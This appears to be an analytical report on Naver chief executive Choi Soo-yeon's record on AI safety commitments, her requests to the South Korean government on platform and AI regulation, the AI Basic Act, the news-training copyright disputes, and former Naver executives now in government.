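In April 2024 Naver reported that its HyperCLOVA X model scored higher for harmlessness than the models it was compared with (The Asia Business Daily's *Naver HyperCLOVA X Scores Higher in Safety Evaluation Than Other LLMs*). This is some evidence that Naver had worked on reducing harmful answers, but Naver chose which models to compare, and harmlessness of this kind has little to do with loss of control.

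Naver does not appear to have published results from any quarterly evaluation under the 2024 framework, so it's hard to know whether the company did the evaluations. Version 2.0 of the framework mentions a "NAVER AI Safety Progress Report" for sharing results regularly, but no edition seems to be public.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant outside assessment. It graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Naver was probably one of the twelve, since few companies had published a framework, and if so it scored between 8% and 34%.

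Some of the study's general criticisms apply to Naver. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable test. Naver's promise to release a system once it has "sufficiently mitigated" the risks has the same weakness. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later revisions without a clear justification. Their study came out before version 2.0, but the loss of the 2024 timetable and the "do not release" rule looks like another example. Naver did give reasons for the wider change. The scores measure written commitments, not how carefully Naver tests its models.

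### The Paris AI Action Summit

Choi herself spoke at the next summit, in Paris, on 11 February 2025. She joined a plenary session on "The Future of Sustainable AI" in front of about 300 people. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, gave the keynote. The other speakers included the Finnish prime minister, Petteri Orpo, and Fatih Birol, head of the International Energy Agency. Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Google's parent company, was the only other business executive on the panel, according to Naver.

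This was probably her most prominent chance to talk about AI safety, but she spoke about diversity in Naver's "digital ecosystem" of creators, sellers and users. She said that AI would give people better search results and suggest products before they asked. Her examples from Webtoon were a tool that recommends series to readers and another that colours artists' drawings. She ended by presenting Naver as a new option that would make AI worldwide more diverse.

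Naver's summary of the talk contains nothing about dangerous capabilities, testing or the Frontier Commitments. The session's theme partly explains this, since speakers on "sustainable AI" are more likely to discuss energy and the economy than weapons or loss of control. Choi could still have connected safety to that theme, but she chose to describe her company's services. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, head of the UN's telecommunications agency, welcomed Naver's participation in the Coalition for Sustainable AI at the same summit.

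### The UN Global Compact and the meeting with Macron

In September 2025 Guterres appointed Choi to the board of the UN Global Compact, which asks companies to follow ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. She was the first Korean member in 17 years, and her term is three years. Naver said the appointment recognised her "Leadership in Global AI Governance". The UN Global Compact gave broader reasons, including her experience of corporate governance, responsible technology and international business. Board members are unpaid and serve in a personal capacity. They advise on strategy and policy, so the position gives her no power to regulate AI.

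At a board meeting in New York on 19 September 2026, Choi proposed that the UN Global Compact (UNGC) use two Naver products, the workplace platform Naver Works and the translation service Papago Plus. She said they could help its more than 70 local networks work together across borders and languages. The two sides have not yet settled the scope and timing of any partnership, according to *Naver offers Papago, Naver Works to support UNGC network* (Jo, 2026). Her proposal to use AI may well be useful, and it would also promote Naver's products, but it does not address AI safety.

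Choi also met the French president, Emmanuel Macron, in spring 2026. According to the headline of Naver's 3 April notice, the meeting was about increasing cooperation between France and South Korea on their "AI ecosystems". The headline doesn't mention safety or any specific proposal by Choi.

### What Choi means by safety

Choi made her clearest statement on AI safety at the launch of the framework in June 2024. She said HyperCLOVA X had proved that culture, geopolitics and local understanding "not only influence AI's performance but also its safety". She wanted an AI ecosystem in which different regional cultures and values could "coexist securely". Earlier that month she had told the Innovate Korea forum that AI "stirs up several concerns", but Jie's report doesn't list them.

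She is right that local knowledge matters for some kinds of safety. A model tested only in English might avoid American racial stereotypes but still repeat Korean prejudices about people from Jeolla, a region in the south-west. Naver's researchers have built Korean datasets to find such biases, and Naver uses them on HyperCLOVA X. It has also made parts of the research public.

The argument is much weaker for the severe risks in Naver's own framework. Instructions for making a biological weapon are dangerous in any culture, and training an AI system on Korean history would not make it safer if it escaped human control. More models from more countries could make misuse harder to prevent, since each developer would need good safeguards. Diversity may be valuable for other reasons, but it can't replace testing for dangerous abilities.

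Naver (2024) made a similar distinction in an article that August, separating technical limitations such as false or biased answers from misuse and loss of control. Choi's own remarks are mostly about the technical limitations. She does not discuss loss of control or catastrophic misuse in her published answers to Donelan, her statement on the framework or Naver's summary of the Paris talk. This is not evidence that she thinks those risks are small, because the texts are short, Naver edited them, and nobody in them asks her about the risks. As chief executive she presumably accepted the framework's warning about human disempowerment, but it is worded as the company's statement.

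Choi has come closest to discussing human control of AI by promising that users of Naver's agent app will decide on payments and bookings themselves. That is a sensible safeguard against unwanted purchases, but it works only as long as the agent follows instructions.

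## What has Choi asked of governments on AI regulation and support?

Choi has mostly asked the South Korean government to regulate online platforms lightly and to support the country's AI industry. Her early requests were general, but by October 2025 she was asking for specific measures to help companies build data centres. She has said very little in public about the AI Basic Act, South Korea's general law on AI. Industry associations and other Naver executives made several of the demands that readers might expect from her.

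### Self-regulation for online platforms

On 24 August 2023, at the event where Naver introduced HyperCLOVA X, Choi asked the government to choose "self-regulation" over "pre-regulation" for online platforms. She said that competition in generative AI crosses borders and that the state should encourage innovation, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver CEO Choi Soo-yeon's 'Wish' Fulfilled... Government to Promote Platform Self-Regulation Law*.

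Pre-regulation means rules that ban certain conduct by large platforms in advance. For example, a pre-regulation law could ban Naver from ranking shops that use Naver Pay above cheaper shops that don't. Under ordinary competition law, the authorities would have to show afterwards that the ranking had harmed competition. With self-regulation, Naver might publish its ranking criteria and let an industry body settle complaints.

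Four weeks later the science ministry and the Korea Communications Commission announced a bill to support self-regulation. Regulators would take a company's own efforts into account when acting on violations, and the state would help industry bodies with the work. Choi had been supporting a policy that the government had already adopted in December 2022, although the newspaper's headline called the announcement her "wish" come true.

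Naver also set up a committee on user protection and self-regulation in September 2023. The committee's second report, *네이버의 자율규제 현황 및 검토* (2025), covers customer complaints, designs that trick users into a choice, and AI safety, among other things. It is Naver's description of its own work, so it can't show whether self-regulation protects users as well as a law would.

The government's preference for self-regulation did not last. Lee Jae-myung became president in June 2025 after promising an Online Platform Fairness Act against unfair practices by large platforms such as Google, Naver and Coupang, according to Bizhankook's *The Blade Pointing at Naver, Google, and Coupang*. Versions of such a law had been under discussion since 2020. *The Future of the Online Platform Regulation Act in South Korea* (Lee, 2025), written that September, described its prospects as even less clear because the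 Trump administration opposed South Korean efforts to regulate large technology companies. American pressure may therefore have delayed the rules Choi was worried about more than her own request did.

Platform rules could also affect Naver's AI. At a National Assembly hearing in February 2025, Park Seong-ho, chairman of the Korea Internet Corporations Association, gave the example of a Naver model that answers questions using Naver's own blogs and maps. He feared that regulators might treat this as unfair preference for Naver's services and block it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*. The same concern would apply to AI Tab, which sends users to Naver's other services.

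### The complaint that Korean companies face stricter rules

South Korean internet companies often complain of "reverse discrimination", meaning that their own country's rules are stricter on them than on foreign competitors. Choi's predecessor, Han Seong-sook, made this complaint at a National Assembly forum in 2020. Buaeri reported in *Hard to Compete One-on-One with Google* that Han said Naver could not beat Google or Facebook one-on-one and asked for the same standards for everyone.

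Buaeri's main example was the collection of personal data. Korean law requires companies to get users' consent first. The rule could apply to foreign companies too, so the complaint was largely about enforcement. Officials could easily inspect Naver's offices and fine it for a violation, but a company that ran its service from California was harder to reach. The Asia Business Daily's *It's Hard to Compete with Google* doubted that the authorities could enforce even fines of up to 20 million won (about $15,000) against foreign companies.

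It also had some basis in how politicians behaved. Opposition lawmakers made little of the absence of Google's Korean executives from a National Assembly audit in October 2020, but demanded that Lee Hae-jin come to answer questions about search algorithms (The Asia Business Daily's *YouTube is Soaring... Government Only Targets Domestic Portals*). A year later Lee told lawmakers he worried that rules meant for American companies would end up restricting Korean ones.

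The complaint has become less convincing since then, at least on personal data. In September 2022 South Korea's privacy regulator fined Google about 69 billion won and Meta about 31 billion won for using people's data for advertising without proper consent. American companies also complain of discrimination against themselves. In December 2024 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected that a platform bill would target certain companies but leave out some of their Korean and Chinese competitors.

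Naver is also dominant in South Korea, with more than twice Google's share of search. Fortune noted that the company was already under government scrutiny for its market power when Choi took over. The Korea Fair Trade Commission, the competition authority, had fined Naver about 26.7 billion won in October 2020 for adjusting its search algorithms in favour of its own shopping and video services. In the video case, the commission objected that Naver had changed the algorithm without informing competitors, according to Lee in *This Time It's Video*. Naver challenged the decisions in court, so they are stronger evidence of scrutiny than of abuse.

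Naver is small compared with Google, but it has power over Korean shops that depend on its search results. Choi's requests rely on the comparison with Google. That comparison is a good reason to enforce rules equally but a poor reason to have fewer of them, because the shops need the same protection whether Naver's main competitor is Korean or American.

### Support for the AI industry

Choi made a broader request on 19 January 2024 at the government's AI High-Level Strategic Dialogue in Seoul. The science minister, Lee Jong-ho, attended, as did executives from Samsung Electronics, the telecoms company KT and other businesses. Choi had just been to CES, the Las Vegas technology fair, where she saw that hardware makers were also coming to depend on a few global companies for AI. She said search, messaging and online shopping had long had this problem, and AI felt like "an additional front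 line".

She asked for "practical government support" so that Korean companies could compete and AI could remain varied, according to The Asia Business Daily. She gave much the same cultural reasons for variety as she would in Jeju six months later. In return, she said, companies would look for partners abroad and try to secure "digital sovereignty". She did not name a sum, a law or a programme, so it is hard to say whether the government gave her what she wanted.

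On 19 February 2025 Choi asked ten members of the National Assembly's science and technology committee, who were visiting Naver's headquarters, to promote the AI industry. She told them that the AI summit in Paris, eight days earlier, had shown her how fiercely countries compete to protect their own companies. She said that the American vice-president, JD Vance, had criticised European AI rules as a burden on American companies, and that China had supported its companies "by any means" and got results such as DeepSeek, a developer whose models had surprised the industry that winter.

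The second example, DeepSeek, is weak evidence that state money produces strong models, because the company grew out of a Chinese hedge fund that paid for its research. China does support its AI industry in many ways. On stage in Paris, Choi had talked about diversity and Naver's services, but when she later described Paris to lawmakers who vote on budgets, she talked about national competition.

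The committee members, from both the ruling and opposition parties, issued a joint statement the same day promising large-scale investment in AI, better infrastructure and changes to AI law, The Asia Business Daily reported. The committee's chair, Choi Min-hee, said the Democratic Party was trying to put 5 trillion won for AI and science into a supplementary budget. The lawmakers had probably agreed on most of this before the visit, so the statement reflects the political mood more than Choi's influence.

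Her most specific requests came on 29 October 2025 at the APEC CEO Summit in Gyeongju, a business meeting alongside the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. In a speech of about ten minutes, she asked for three measures for AI data centres:

- larger tax incentives
- simpler administrative procedures
- looser rules on where companies can build.

She also supported a special law on AI data centres that the government and the National Assembly were preparing. According to Naver, she called it an "institutional foundation" for moving South Korean industry towards AI. At the end of the speech, she acknowledged that data centres cause problems with power supply and the environment, and said solving them would take a joint effort.

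The rules she wanted to loosen exist partly because of those problems. Since June 2024, for example, a new facility that would draw 10 megawatts or more has generally had to pass an assessment of its effect on the power grid. Faster approval would help a company that needs computing power soon, but it would leave less time to check whether the local grid can handle the load. Choi did not say which procedures she would drop.

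The APEC requests also differ from the earlier ones in whom they would help. Tax relief for data centres would benefit any company that builds them in South Korea, including Amazon Web Services, whose chief executive, Matt Garman, spoke in the same session. Naver's own stake in such measures is growing, since it now rents computing power to other AI companies and is expanding its data centre in Sejong. The speech excerpts that Naver published in December 2025 leave out the three requests and focus on cultural diversity and benefits for everyone.

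### The AI Basic Act

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. It combines measures to promote the industry with duties for companies. The strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI used in areas where it may significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. A Naver model that a bank used to decide on loans would probably count as high-impact.

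Park raised objections to three parts of the law at the hearing in February 2025:

| Part of the law | What it provides for | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact AI | Inspection and certification beforehand, notice to users, a risk management plan and an impact assessment | The definition is hard to pin down |
| Labelling | Companies must disclose that generative AI produced the content | There are too few exemptions |
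| Inspections | Officials may visit a company and examine its records after a complaint or report | Officials might infringe companies' rights |

Park asked for a grace period of two to three years for the law's regulatory parts, while the parts that promote the industry would start at once. Naver belongs to his association, which made the request, but Choi does not appear to have repeated it. Ha Jung-woo, then head of AI development at Naver, raised the doubts about having a general law at all. In August 2024 he recommended that the government and parliament work on narrower laws to promote AI and educate users, according to MLex's *South Korea fears losing race for AI leadership, Naver's AI expert says* (2024).

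Choi seems to have taken no public position on the Act. Her closest comment was the one about Vance, which suggests that she sees AI rules partly as a tool of economic competition. It doesn't show whether she thinks the Korean law is too strict.

Companies got part of the delay they wanted. The government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year, and for now officials mainly give guidance. The maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000). In June 2026 the National Information Society Agency, a public body, agreed to work with the AI and software industry association on putting the law into practice (김 (2026), in *김형철 NIA 원장, 첫 현장 행보…KOSA 손잡고 AI 정책·법제 강화*). The Reuters Institute's *South Korea*, a survey of the country's news media, mentions continuing concerns about labelling, what counts as "high-impact" and who is accountable when something goes wrong.

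The law may soon change. In September 2026 twelve lawmakers proposed a bill that would let people request an explanation or review of AI decisions, because they thought the Act focused too much on industry, technology and safety (김 (2026), in *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의…공공서비스·국민 권리 강화*). On 6 November the national AI strategy committee decided that the government should generally amend existing laws, including the Basic Act, before writing new ones. The exception is defence and national security, which the Act does not cover and for which the committee wants a separate law (김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). That could matter to Naver Cloud, which has been presenting its models to the armed forces.

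### News articles as training data

South Korea's newspapers and broadcasters accuse Naver of training HyperCLOVA and HyperCLOVA X on their articles without permission or payment. The newspapers complained to the competition authority, and the broadcasters sued.

The Korea Newspaper Association first asked the Fair Trade Commission to intervene in December 2023, and filed a formal complaint against Naver on 24 April 2025. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Newspaper Association Files Complaint with Fair Trade Commission Against Naver*, the association accused Naver of training its models on news without explicit consent or proper compensation, and of refusing to say which articles it had used. It also said that Naver's AI search services sometimes distorted articles or cited the wrong source, and that their summaries reduced visits to the newspapers' own sites. The association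 considers these practices an abuse of Naver's dominant position in search and online news. Naver replied that it does not use news without consent. The commission does not appear to have announced a decision.

The three main broadcasters, KBS, MBC and SBS, sued Naver in January 2025 for copyright infringement and unfair competition. They want damages and a ban on using their articles for training. *Broadcasters sue Naver for copyright violations* (Lee, 2025) reports that the broadcasters' association had twice asked Naver for compensation before the lawsuit and received no clear answer.

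Naver's defence rests mainly on its contract terms with news partners, which allowed it to use their material to improve services and research new ones. Naver argues that this covers training a language model. It changed the terms in June 2023 and says it has not trained on news without consent since then (The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Faces Lawsuit for Unauthorized Use of Articles by AI*). The change does not settle what happened to the articles it had used earlier. The broadcasters reply that they agreed to let Naver show their news on its site, not to let it train AI on that news.

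In August 2026 Naver told the court that it had informed the broadcasters of its AI plans in 2018 and 2020. The broadcasters dispute that it informed them adequately, and say today's generative AI appeared years after the agreements (Yoo (2026), in *Naver's pre-ChatGPT AI disclosures disputed in South Korean copyright trial*). This dispute is probably central to the case. A phrase like "research for new services" is broad enough to include a language model, but the broadcasters can reasonably say they would have asked for more money if they had known what Naver would build. In September Naver also argued that the training was fair use, an exception in copyright law (Yoo (2026), in *Naver maintains contracts shield it from broadcasters' AI copyright claims*).

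At the first hearing of the three broadcasters' lawsuit against Naver, in September 2025, the court asked them to identify the works that Naver had infringed and pointed out that copyright does not protect current affairs reporting (The Asia Business Daily's *First Hearing in AI Lawsuit Between Three Major Broadcasters and Naver*). Identifying the works is hard because Naver keeps its training data secret. In October 2025, South Korean newspapers asked for the AI Basic Act to require disclosure of training data (MLex's *South Korean newspapers demand AI law revision over training-data issues*, 2025).

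Arguments ended on 1 December 2026, and the court will rule on 4 February 2027. It will be the first South Korean judgment on whether an AI company may train on news articles, according to 이 (2026), in *지상파 3사·네이버 'AI 무단학습' 소송 내년 2월 선고*. The broadcasters first sought 200 million won each and now estimate their losses at 41 billion to 47.7 billion won, based partly on their news production costs. The higher figure is about a tenth of Naver's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026. A ban on training, or a precedent that led other publishers to sue, could cost Naver much more.

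The broadcasters also sued OpenAI in February 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Terrestrial Big Three File First Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*. Their dispute with Naver is therefore a poor example of reverse discrimination, although they did sue Naver first.

Naver has had a similar problem with its own users, who had to agree when they signed up that it could train AI on their blog and forum posts. Ha told the National Assembly in October 2024 that the company was considering changing those terms, because users and the Fair Trade Commission might see them differently from Naver (The Asia Business Daily's *Naver "Under Review for Changes" on Mandatory Agreement*).

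Choi does not appear to have commented publicly on either news dispute. However, her case for sovereign AI stresses local knowledge, and news articles are one of the best sources from which a model can learn about South Korea. This makes it easier for publishers to argue that Naver should pay for their articles.

### Former Naver executives in government

Several former Naver executives now make or influence the policies Choi has asked about. Han Seong-sook became minister for small businesses and startups in July 2025 and prime minister on 1 July 2026. Ha Jung-woo left Naver in June 2025 to become President Lee's senior secretary for AI. As standing vice-chair of the national AI strategy committee, he led the November 2026 meeting on AI law. Chae Hwi-young, who ran the company in the 2000s when it was called NHN, became culture minister in July 2025. His ministry handles copyright policy.

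Supporters of these appointments hope that people who have built technology companies will make better AI policy, and make it faster. Han has prioritised using AI across government, wants to open more public data to AI developers, and has promised to remove rules that hold back innovation. Choi has asked for much the same. But President Lee had made AI central to his programme before he chose Han, so the similarity is weak evidence that Naver influences the government.

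Critics' worry about conflicts of interest is reasonable even if nobody acts improperly. Naver competes for computing power and research projects that the government awards, and the government will help decide what happens to the platform bill. Former colleagues may understand Naver's problems better than those of a small publisher or an online seller.

The decisions so far do not clearly show favouritism. In January 2026, when Ha was the president's AI secretary and Han was a minister, the science ministry removed Naver Cloud from the national foundation model project. In September, with Han as prime minister, the same ministry chose a Naver Cloud consortium to build a cybersecurity model.
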